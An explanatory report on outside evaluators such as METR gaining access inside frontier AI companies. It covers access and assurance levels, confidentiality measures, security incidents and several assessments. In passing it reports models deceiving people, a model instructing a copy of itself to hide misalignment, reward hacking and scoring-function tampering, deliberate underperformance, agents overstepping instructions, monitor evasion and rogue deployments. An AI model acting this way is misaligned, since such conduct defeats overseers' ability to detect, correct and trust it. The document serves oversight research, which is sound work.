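# Outside evaluators inside AI companies: access, public reporting and company responses

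## What is third-party access, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Third-party access means that an artificial intelligence (AI) company lets an outside organisation examine non-public models, records and staff knowledge to judge how dangerous the company's systems are and how well the company controls them. The companies are frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The outside organisations, called third-party evaluators, are nonprofits, government institutes and some commercial firms. One of them, the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), has run pilot risk assessments with all four of those companies and with Amazon. Access can mean a few days of queries to an unreleased model, or a desk in the company's office and a login to its internal tools.

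### What outsiders cannot see

The staff of a frontier developer know how they trained a model, what it did when they used it internally, which of those episodes alarmed them, and which tests they had to rush before launch. Everyone else gets the finished product and a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, reviewed outside assessment as of December 2025 and found that system cards often omit how the testers worked and sometimes do not name the outside groups involved. Readers of public material also cannot tell whether the company softened or omitted a bad result.

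For an evaluation in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR access to a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and described incidents from its internal records. METR (2026) reported that in some of these incidents, the model had tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what its developers intended. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and disclosed the behaviour. But if later models appear to misbehave less often, they might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ordinary pre-release tests cannot determine whether the improvement is real, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

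Brundage and colleagues expect non-public information to become more important over time. Developers may keep their most dangerous systems in-house or offer them only to selected customers. They already withhold some details about biological and chemical risks to avoid helping attackers. Systems built from several interacting models are also harder to understand from their output alone. More capable models may deliberately underperform on tests.

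Developers test their own models, but Brundage and colleagues argue that close-knit teams stop voicing doubts, and that the company deciding whether a model is safe enough to release is also competing to release it quickly. British and American government institutes have found safety problems in unreleased models that insiders had missed or had not yet dealt with, and the developers addressed them before launch. Somebody chose to make these cases public, so we cannot tell from them how often outside evaluation makes a difference.

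If AI companies published everything they know about their models, some details would help attackers, others would reveal legitimate trade secrets, and much of the rest would mean little to readers without the expertise to interpret it. Anthropic reasons along similar lines. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company wants to narrow the gap between what it knows about its models and what its evaluators know, without making everything public. Third-party access is a compromise in which a few people see the evidence and the public gets their conclusions and has to trust them.

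### Evaluations, audits and risk reports

The field's terms are new, and people use them loosely. For Brundage and colleagues, an evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses a model or the organisation that operates it. In the most common form, researchers give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. "Assessment" covers both evaluation and verification. An audit is a systematic examination of a company's records, technology and claims by a qualified party, which gives others assurance that the claims are accurate or that the company meets a standard. Even Brundage and colleagues use the term inconsistently. They state that frontier AI auditing as they define it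 does not yet exist, but then count a METR review among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

A risk report goes further than a system card because the developer states how much risk it thinks its systems pose and supports that conclusion with evidence, giving reviewers a specific argument to challenge. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. Anthropic gave METR unpublished material for its review of that argument (METR, 2026).

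Non-public information includes internal models, training records, incident logs, and things employees know but have never written down. Evaluators normally receive it under a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that binds them to keep it confidential. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements, under which even the evaluator's own results from an unreleased model count as OpenAI's confidential information.

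### Checking a claim and reaching a judgement

An evaluator can check a company's claims or form its own view. OpenAI chose the first approach for gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Because a malicious user might retrain the model into a dangerous biological or hacking tool, OpenAI's staff tried to do so themselves and measured how far they got. Few organisations outside the big developers could have repeated the experiment, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the procedure in response and gave reasons for the recommendations it rejected. This kind of review is limited because the company assembles the material, which will not cover dangers that nobody at the company thought of.

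In an independent assessment, the evaluator chooses the methods but may still rely on information from the company. METR usually measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with 50% reliability. This was hard to measure for GPT-5.6 Sol because METR detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested on the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither number robust, and its conclusion that the model was not far beyond its rivals rested partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

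### One model or the whole company

An accurate test of one model can still mislead. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating one part of a company as if it represented the whole. The public flagship may be the best-behaved of a developer's models, while a research version with wider permissions runs inside the company. The same model can become riskier once the company connects a new tool to it or relaxes a filter. A model that refuses harmful requests in a single chat may still do damage inside a program that chains many actions together. A company can also protect its public service well but leave its stored weights poorly secured, and a thief who took the weights could run the model with none of the safeguards.

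The alternative is to assess the company, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* did for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR asked whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Testing a released product could not have answered that, because the answer depends on the company's monitoring and security as much as on the model. But METR designed the exercise to recur at intervals not tied to releases, so a developer could launch a much stronger model between two rounds. Testing each new model is therefore still useful.

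### From access to action

An evaluator's knowledge protects nobody while it stays in the evaluator's head. For outside scrutiny to reduce risk, five things have to happen in order:

1. The company gives the evaluator access to the evidence.
2. The evaluator turns the evidence into a sound assessment.
3. The evaluator publishes its conclusions.
4. The company responds in public.
5. Employees, investors, customers or regulators act on what they have learned.

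Suppose a company's internal coding agent has three times switched off the logging that records its actions, and the company's incident log lists all three episodes. An evaluator given access only to the released chatbot would not learn of them. An evaluator given the log but only four days to read it might attribute the episodes to ordinary software faults. Even if the evaluator diagnoses the problem correctly, the contract might let the company remove the finding from the report, so the public would not learn of it. If the finding is published, the company might reply only that it takes safety seriously, leaving readers unable to tell whether anyone repaired the logging. Or it might say that the repair will wait until after the next launch. If no employee, investor, customer or regulator then objects, the company faces no consequences for the delay and the agent keeps running unrecorded.

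A company may fix a fault that an evaluator reports privately, as developers did after the government tests. But the fix depends on the company's goodwill, and outsiders cannot check the result.

### Outside testing since 2023

According to TIME, OpenAI researcher Beth Barnes left the company in 2022 to found ARC Evals, a project within the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC). The project became METR in December 2023. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave ARC early versions of the model. To test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources, ARC ran the model in a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether that program, with a cloud server and a little money, could earn more and set up further copies. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person and hiding traces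 on a server. In the best-known episode, the model asked a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and claimed to have a vision impairment when the worker asked whether it was a robot.

ARC found the versions of GPT-4 it tested ineffective at replicating on their own. However, it could not fine-tune them, and it had no access to the version OpenAI released, which had a longer context and was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that a reliable judgement would require both fine-tuning and testing the released version. ARC also worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right to share its findings outside the company.

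Many people in AI safety assumed that METR had a standing role at the big developers. In 2024 AI Lab Watch, a blog on the companies' safety practices, corrected this assumption, reporting that METR had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 and seemed to have had no special access since. The blog's list of access arrangements had "currently nothing" for OpenAI and for Anthropic. Google DeepMind had shared two Gemini models with outside groups, but only with safety training in place and without permission to fine-tune. The list relied on public information, so it may have missed private arrangements.

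Several companies had used external red-teaming, in which subject experts probe a model freely for perhaps ten hours each. According to the blog, this was not a substitute for test suites that specialists had spent about 10,000 hours developing. The companies' reasons for holding back included the risk of product leaks and, in Anthropic's case, the engineering effort that working with METR had required. The tests also had weaknesses, and METR's policy director, Chris Painter, told TIME in the same year that "the evals are not ready."

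By 2025 the complaint was that evaluators had too little time. On April 11 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, citing the same report, put the period for GPT-4 at six months. On April 16 OpenAI (2025) wrote in the system card for its reasoning model o3 that METR had spent 15 days evaluating o3 and a smaller related model, with access to a subset of the company's internal results.

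In fifteen days, METR found that o3 tampered with the scoring function in 5 of 24 runs of a task that called for faster code. That was too little time to provide much reassurance, and METR cautioned that testing a model only after training has finished supports limited conclusions about safety. Testing periods have remained short. NPR reported in September 2026 that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model, although a standard that several evaluators have adopted states that 20 or more business days are often necessary.

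From the summer of 2025 the companies began to share more than the models themselves:

- In summer 2025 OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" for METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which made METR (2025) more confident that its results were not misleading.
- In October 2025 METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models.
- In February and March 2026 four developers took part in METR's company-wide pilot.
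- Also in 2026, METR investigated how AI agents had behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.
- In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company, and executives of six AI companies signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.
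- On October 15, 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported.

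## What does an evaluator need to see, and how can company secrets be protected?

An evaluator can miss a dangerous capability that a model has (a false negative) or report one that it does not have (a false positive). Both errors are more likely when the evaluator sees little. If a model refuses a question about nerve agents, it may lack the knowledge or be following its safety training, and a tester who sees only the refusal cannot tell which. If a model seems to have broken out of a test environment, the cause may be a fault in the environment, which the tester will discover only by rerunning the test. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model, information about it, and time to work, and argues that more of each reduces both kinds of error.

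### The model

Anyone can test a public product, but the results are weak evidence of what the underlying model can do. The company's filters block some requests, refusals hide what the model could answer, and query limits can prevent a tester from running enough trials for a statistically sound result. These tests also can't begin until the company has released the model.

A developer can instead provide a "helpful-only" version of the model that has not been trained to refuse requests. It can also let the evaluator switch off the classifiers, which are separate filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs. The evaluator can then see what a user could do after getting past every safeguard, and can switch the classifiers back on to see how much they help. This is still black-box access, in which the evaluator only sends text and reads the replies. No set of prompts covers everything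 a user might type, so the result depends heavily on the evaluator's skill. Charnock and colleagues add that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers for a behaviour.

The chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer or action, helps explain a result. Suppose a model fails a hacking task after writing that it had better not look too capable. Without the reasoning, the failure would look like incompetence. But the reasoning is only useful if training has not taught the model to make it look acceptable. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend), warned of this in a July 2026 essay. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, Apollo thinks that a developer who keeps responding to alarming reasoning by training on nicer-looking examples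 may end up close to penalising the model for what it writes. An evaluator who reads chains of thought therefore also needs to know how the company's training may have shaped them.

Apollo mainly asks for checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training. It expects signs of scheming to appear partway through training but no longer be visible in the final version, which is the one everybody tests. Apollo has tested checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. MINT Research reports that in one scenario about breaking a promise, a late checkpoint sided with the grader against the developer's preferences 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one. Testing only the late checkpoint would have revealed the tendency but not its growth. The experiment does not show signs of scheming appearing and then disappearing from view, the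 pattern Apollo fears most.

Grey-box access gives the evaluator partial access to the model's inner workings. The evaluator might see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to choose each possible next word or word fragment. These can be used to measure a rare behaviour without waiting for it to occur. The evaluator might also fine-tune the model, by training it further on examples the evaluator chooses, to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss.

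White-box access includes a model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it works) and its gradients (which show how changes to the network would alter its output). Researchers can use activations to look for internal patterns associated with lying or deliberate underperformance. These methods have worked on models with public weights, but as of January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried them on a closed model. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let the evaluator send instructions, so the evaluator does not need a copy.

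### Records and people

Training records help an evaluator guess what a model may have learned. A list of the topics the company excluded from the data is useful, but the share of the data that deals with, say, dangerous pathogens is more useful. For models that learn by trial and error, Apollo also wants to see the tasks, the reward signals and the model's recorded attempts. An evaluator's test can establish that a model pretends to share its developer's aims during that test. It is worse if the same pretence appears in the training records, because training will have rewarded it repeatedly.

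The hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face shows what evaluators miss without these records. OpenAI later found that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and that training had then reinforced it. METR's investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. But the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training, so the public has only OpenAI's account of this, as MINT Research explains.

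An evaluator who sees the company's internal test results can check whether the published scores are a flattering selection. A formal yes-or-no statement from the company, called an attestation, might confirm that no internal information contradicts the evaluator's findings. An evaluator with full transcripts could also tell whether a low score reflected the model's limits or a poor test.

An incident log covers behaviour in real use, which no test fully reproduces, but it contains only what the monitoring caught and somebody thought worth recording. Interviews can fill some of the gaps, since employees remember incidents that nobody recorded. Brundage and colleagues would also use interviews to compare written policy with how staff make decisions in practice. For example, an engineer may have completed every item on a release checklist but remember having only an hour to do it. Internal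 messages are harder to tailor to an audit because staff wrote them before anyone knew what an auditor would ask. They also contain a lot that is unrelated to safety, and Brundage and colleagues include them only in their two most demanding kinds of audit.

METR had different levels of access for two reviews of the same Anthropic document. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only Anthropic's internal version of its August report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published 16 days later, Anthropic also shared extensive non-public data. METR stated the basis of each review at the top, and without those notes readers would have had good reason to give the two equal weight.

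### Time and computing power

Charnock and colleagues say that an evaluator with less than about three weeks can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but usually cannot design a new test or repeat a failed one. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An opinion article in The New Indian Express, *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, mentions a report that the institute's testing windows had shrunk from five weeks to five days, but does not identify the source of the figures.

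But giving evaluators more time can delay a release. If the developer keeps changing the model in the meantime, the evaluator may finish testing a version that nobody will use. Apollo thinks its checkpoint tests would avoid the delay because they can run while training continues.

Evaluators also need computing power to run long tasks many times. For the most demanding audits, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see the company's computing records too. An auditor who can account for how the company used its chips will notice a large training run that the company failed to mention.

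One kind of access rarely substitutes for another. For example, a complete description of the training data may not help an evaluator find a backdoor that would be visible in the model's activations.

### Access levels and assurance levels

Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three access levels, which they think correspond to standards in a European code of practice:

- **AL1** is black-box access with few details about the model. The evaluator can use checkpoints, a helpful-only version and chains of thought, can switch classifiers on and off, and has at least 20 business days. It suits minor updates and low-risk models.
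- **AL2** adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, the classifiers' responses and a detailed account of the company's own tests. Charnock and colleagues recommend it for significant jumps in capability and think that developers could offer it today.
- **AL3** adds white-box access, a breakdown of the training data, full internal evaluation reports and more than 20 business days. It is for cases where the decision to release depends on the result.

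Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) instead grade how far a reader can rely on the conclusion of a company audit, given what the auditor saw and how much it took on trust. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain, and the dates are what they expected in January 2026.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can use | Estimated cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
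| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, chains of thought, written company statements, interviews with key staff | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, records of decisions and past incidents, interviews across departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, internal messages about safety, authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
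| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

The lower two levels can catch mistakes and sloppiness, but they are less likely to catch fraud. An AAL-3 auditor should detect most concealment. AAL-4 is meant to satisfy a reader, such as a foreign government checking compliance with a treaty, who assumes the company will cheat whenever it can.

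### One claim at every level

Suppose a developer says, "Our internal agents have not tried to evade oversight." Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies do not make structured claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or refute. This statement has that problem. For example, an agent that deletes a log file may be hiding something or freeing disk space. The evaluator and the company first have to agree which agents and months the claim covers and what counts as trying. One clear episode would then refute the claim, but confirming it would be much harder.

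The claim concerns agents that the public cannot use, so testing the public product does not help. At AL1, the evaluator can give the internal model a task that would be easier with the monitor switched off, repeat the task several hundred times and read the model's reasoning. If the model switches the monitor off, it is inclined to evade oversight in at least one setting. If it never does, it may be well behaved or may have recognised the test.

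AL2 makes rare behaviour easier to find. If the model would switch off the monitor once in 10,000 runs, a thousand ordinary test runs would miss this about nine times out of ten, yet a company that ran its agents a million times a month could expect 100 attempts. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can estimate the chance of the crucial step directly. At AL3, the evaluator can also search the activations for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose.

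Even with AL3 access, an evaluator cannot confirm the claim. Charnock and colleagues designed their levels for testing dangerous capabilities, and none of the three includes incident logs, staff interviews or internal messages. An evaluator could understand the model thoroughly and still not know what it did in day-to-day use last month.

How much of that evidence the auditor sees depends on the assurance level. At AAL-1, the auditor would rely mostly on the company's word. It could report that the company knows of no attempts and that three weeks of testing found nothing to contradict this. It might also notice an obvious gap, such as agents that nobody monitors.

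At AAL-2, the auditor could read the records of past incidents, interview the engineers who run the agents and examine a sample of logs. If it draws *n* transcripts at random and finds no attempt, the highest rate of attempts, *p*, compatible with this result at 95% confidence solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean transcripts, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one run in 1,000 contains an attempt. A million runs could still include up to about 1,000 with an attempt. The calculation assumes that the transcripts are complete and that the reader would recognise an attempt.

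An AAL-3 auditor could watch continuously and read staff messages about anything suspicious. But Brundage and colleagues note that auditors at this level assume the monitoring works as intended. That assumption is too strong for this claim, because the monitor would miss an agent that evaded oversight. The auditor would have to test the monitor by attacking it. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks doing this at OpenAI and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic earlier in 2026.

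AAL-4 is designed to guard against a dishonest company, but its tamper-evident logs would also help against a dishonest model, since an agent could not delete its traces unnoticed. The auditor could then confirm that no agent switched off, altered or bypassed the agreed monitors during the agreed period, which is a narrower claim than the original. An agent might still escape notice by hiding instructions to its successors in ordinary-looking code.

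### What METR wants companies to show

In June 2025, METR published a note on what companies should share about the risks of frontier models. PulseAugur's machine-written summary, *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, lists among the things to share information about training and about what internal models can do, including unreleased ones. METR also warned that requiring developers to disclose the risks they find gives them a reason not to look, and that disclosure could help competitors. It therefore suggested that companies could share some information only with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries.

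A METR note from July 2026 covers what outsiders should be able to investigate after an AI agent acts against its developer's intentions. Under METR's approach, they would read transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

By autumn 2026, METR had organised its requests around loss of control, the danger that AI systems escape human direction. Its proposal has three parts:

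- **Alignment.** What do a developer's internal incidents reveal about its models, and might training be suppressing evidence of something worse? An evaluator would need the incident records and the training history together.
- **Control.** Could the developer's internal agents do serious harm without anyone catching them? The evaluator needs to see the agents' permissions and the monitoring, and preferably to attack the monitoring.
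- **Acceleration of AI research.** How much faster are a developer's models improving because AI does part of the research? Much of the evidence is commercial, such as how staff use the models and how quickly internal versions improve.

Four developers already provided some of this for METR's pilot in early 2026. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast they were progressing.

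### What companies stand to lose

The part about acceleration creates the sharpest conflict, because data showing how a company speeds up its research may also show a rival how to do it. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying the question. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence, which its co-founder Sam McCandlish said was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their own research. Outsiders cannot judge whether that was true of every redacted item.

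Other secrets are more useful to attackers than to competitors. An evaluator who tests safeguards ends up with a list of ways around them. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Even log-probabilities are sensitive, since researchers have used them to infer details of a model's size and architecture. The company may also fear embarrassment if alarming behaviour becomes public, but that is a poor reason to keep an evaluator out.

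An evaluator who has spent two months watching how one company trains its models will remember what they saw when they move to the next, even if they copied no files. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several developers could inadvertently pass on such knowledge.

Outside evaluations also take up staff time. Employees have to prepare documents, set up accounts, answer questions and supervise the visitors, often in the weeks before a launch, when they are busiest. A single liaison officer and standard contract terms would help. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage all of these problems, largely because other industries do. Banks and drug makers have admitted inspectors for decades, although few of those inspectors could learn an idea that would save a competitor months of work.

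### Devices, silos and codenames

The simplest protection is to keep the material at the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest that evaluators either work on the premises or use laptops that the company issues, secures and monitors. For example, an evaluator might sign a non-disclosure agreement and receive a laptop with a temporary account. The account would open only the files the task requires, and the system would record each one opened. The most sensitive documents would stay in a reading room. The account would expire automatically when the work ends. Chains of thought may reveal small secrets across thousands of pages, so for these Apollo would also limit how much data can leave the company's machines.

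This arrangement lets the company watch the evaluator. A developer that can see which files an auditor opens can tell what the auditor suspects, and one that sees the test questions can train a model to answer them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments in which the company can neither observe nor influence the tests. An employee with something awkward to report may also hesitate to send it to a company laptop.

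Evaluators also have to protect the information they take away. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within METR, and begins the names of documents and chat channels with the level. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and refer to the developer as the "playful-panda lab". Only the researchers evaluating a model can query it or read its output.

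New METR employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also warns them about less obvious leaks. For example, a calendar entry may appear on the screen outside a meeting room, and a bet on a public forecasting site may give away inside knowledge. Saying that METR does not have access to one model can reveal that it has access to another. Staff keep a log of slips and near-misses, and METR praises people who report them.

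METR's published rules restrict what staff may say about developers, but they do not mention a waiting period for someone who moves from an assignment at one developer to an assignment at its rival. Comments on a developer must rest on public information, and METR asks employees to avoid sweeping remarks, such as saying that no lab is close to some capability. For audits, Brundage and colleagues recommend a stricter model used in company mergers, in which a "clean team" sees the other side's secrets and stays out of any decision where knowing them would create a conflict. Applied to evaluators, this could mean that a person who has studied one company's training methods does not advise another on training. A complete ban on working at two companies would have serious drawbacks, because experts in detecting scheming are scarce and outsiders can compare companies, which insiders cannot do.

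### Attacks on METR

In 2026, two security incidents tested METR's defences. METR (2026) published an account of both.

In March, a METR researcher without access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had used AI to write the app that controlled the agents, and a bug in the app disabled its login without any warning. An attacker found the server and got an access key to a developer's public models by asking one of the agents for it. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to consume about $600,000 worth of credits. METR did not notice at first because its own tests use many credits and produce many odd error messages, and because the developer had donated the credits and so sent no bill.

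In May, after a tip-off, METR watched attackers search its public systems for weaknesses with AI agents and try to trick its staff into giving up passwords. The attackers seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. During the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a database through its public website. The database was supposed to contain only output from non-sensitive models, but somebody had included sensitive model output by mistake. An independent security researcher discovered the flaw and told METR. The attackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or read any private data.

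METR and its security consultants concluded that no sensitive information had leaked. The internal barriers limited the damage in March, when the carelessly secured server belonged to someone who held no secrets. The May incident is more worrying because people had put data in the wrong confidentiality grade, and graded confidentiality works only if they choose the right one. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public website from its internal systems and set up alerts for unusual use of its keys.

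An evaluator that works with several developers is an attractive target, since one break-in could expose secrets from all of them. It also probably has a much smaller security team than the developers do. This strengthens the case for leaving the most sensitive records on company machines, even though the company can then monitor the evaluator's work.

### A double-blind test of Gemini

In the summer of 2026, Google and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage leads, tried a way of testing a model without either side handing over its secrets. Google wanted to protect the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model, and AVERI its test questions, which came from an unused reserve set belonging to the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Evaluators normally send their questions to the developer's servers in readable form, so the developer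 could keep them.

The test used a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. MINT Research describes the procedure, which in outline had four steps:

1. Google and AVERI agreed on the code that the enclave would run. Both had trade secrets in their code, so each could black out parts of it. A checking program ensured that the blacked-out parts could call only functions on an approved list, none of which could send data over the network.
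2. The hardware produced a signed report of what the enclave was running, which allowed both sides to check that it was the code they had approved.
3. Google supplied the encrypted weights and AVERI the encrypted questions. The enclave would start only when both had given permission.
4. The model answered the questions inside the enclave. Only AVERI could decrypt the answers, which it graded before giving Google a confidential report.

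An earlier 2024 demonstration with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used the obsolete model GPT-2 and five rows of test data. The new trial used a commercial product, and its designers put the extra computing at under 5%. Most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review.

The trial fell short of its design in several ways. Rewriting all of Gemini's code in an inspectable form was too much work, so AVERI accepted some parts it could not check. Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. The model fitted on a single chip, whereas larger ones need many. The partners published the method but no safety score, so the public learned nothing about how safe Gemini is.

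Better engineering could fix most of this. It is harder to fix the fact that an enclave protects only what somebody puts into it. An enclave suits a test with private questions and answers that an evaluator can grade. If an evaluator wanted to check whether internal agents had evaded oversight, the company could load its logs into an enclave and let the evaluator search them without reading the rest of them, but the evaluator would still need another way to find out whether the company had loaded all of its logs.

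## How have assessments based on internal information worked so far?

METR's assessments are the best documented of those based on internal information. METR published the main terms of its projects along with the findings, so readers can see how much the evaluators accepted without verification.

### Anthropic's pilot sabotage report

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk from Anthropic's released models was very low but not fully negligible. They called the report practice for obligations Anthropic might later have under its own safety policy. Their argument covered nine routes from sabotage to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. It relied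 on three claims about Claude Opus 4: the model was unreliable on long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

METR's task was to criticise this argument, a smaller job than assessing the risk from scratch. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared a draft with a small METR team on August 20 and opened a joint chat channel for questions. The team could read the draft with and without its planned redactions. It also received an unredacted internal review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence behind a decision that Opus 4 had not crossed one of the company's danger thresholds. Anthropic let METR ask Apollo Research what it had noticed when testing an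 early version of the model. The published review, dated October 28, covers the October 26 draft.

METR asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on. One was that no training had quietly reduced a relevant ability. Another was that nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose at any stage of training, and that the company's monitoring would probably have caught it if it had happened. Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain why. METR could not publish the answers, but it asked Anthropic to let Anthropic employees read them.

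METR also wanted to question employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one person. That employee's account did not differ substantially from the checklist, but one interview is a weak check on the whole company.

The follow-up questions were more productive. Anthropic had first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR attributed the original answer to miscommunication inside the company. The correction mattered because much of Anthropic's case depended on being able to read the model's reasoning. If METR had accepted the checklist without asking for details,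 it would have relied on an assurance that Anthropic could not support.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but had reservations about the reasoning. Training might have taught Opus 4 to misbehave, or to recognise a test, without writing anything suspicious in its chain of thought. METR considered this unlikely to cause serious harm, partly because the model's abilities were limited, a reason that applies less to more capable models. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. Anthropic had used the estimate to argue that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than a predecessor.

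When it released the review, METR warned that it had assumed good faith on many points and that the process would not withstand a developer trying to game it. A dishonest company could have given false answers on the checklist or avoided recording awkward episodes. METR recommended that Anthropic put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents and share them with reviewers, because a company's claim to have found nothing concerning is convincing only if it has looked. Not all of METR's later reviews have been favourable. In May 2026, METR judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

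### Four developers in one month

For the Frontier Risk Report, METR built its own case. The assessment covered February 16 to March 16, 2026, and METR published the results in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied the internal models and information described earlier, and some evidence came from incidents that companies reported privately to METR. METR also ran its own tests. Its *Progress Report* (2026) lists six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure.

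METR organised the evidence as a detective might, under means, motive and opportunity:

- **Means.** Agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was cheap to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.
- **Motive.** On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions in order to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.
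- **Opportunity.** The companies' monitoring varied in quality but had caught many instances of harmful behaviour. The most advanced models still needed to reason in ordinary language to do hard things, so METR expected that monitoring their reasoning would probably work.

METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

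Each company received a private report and then decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish. No company had the right to approve the public report or its conclusions. METR sent the companies a near-final draft a week before publication to give them notice, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

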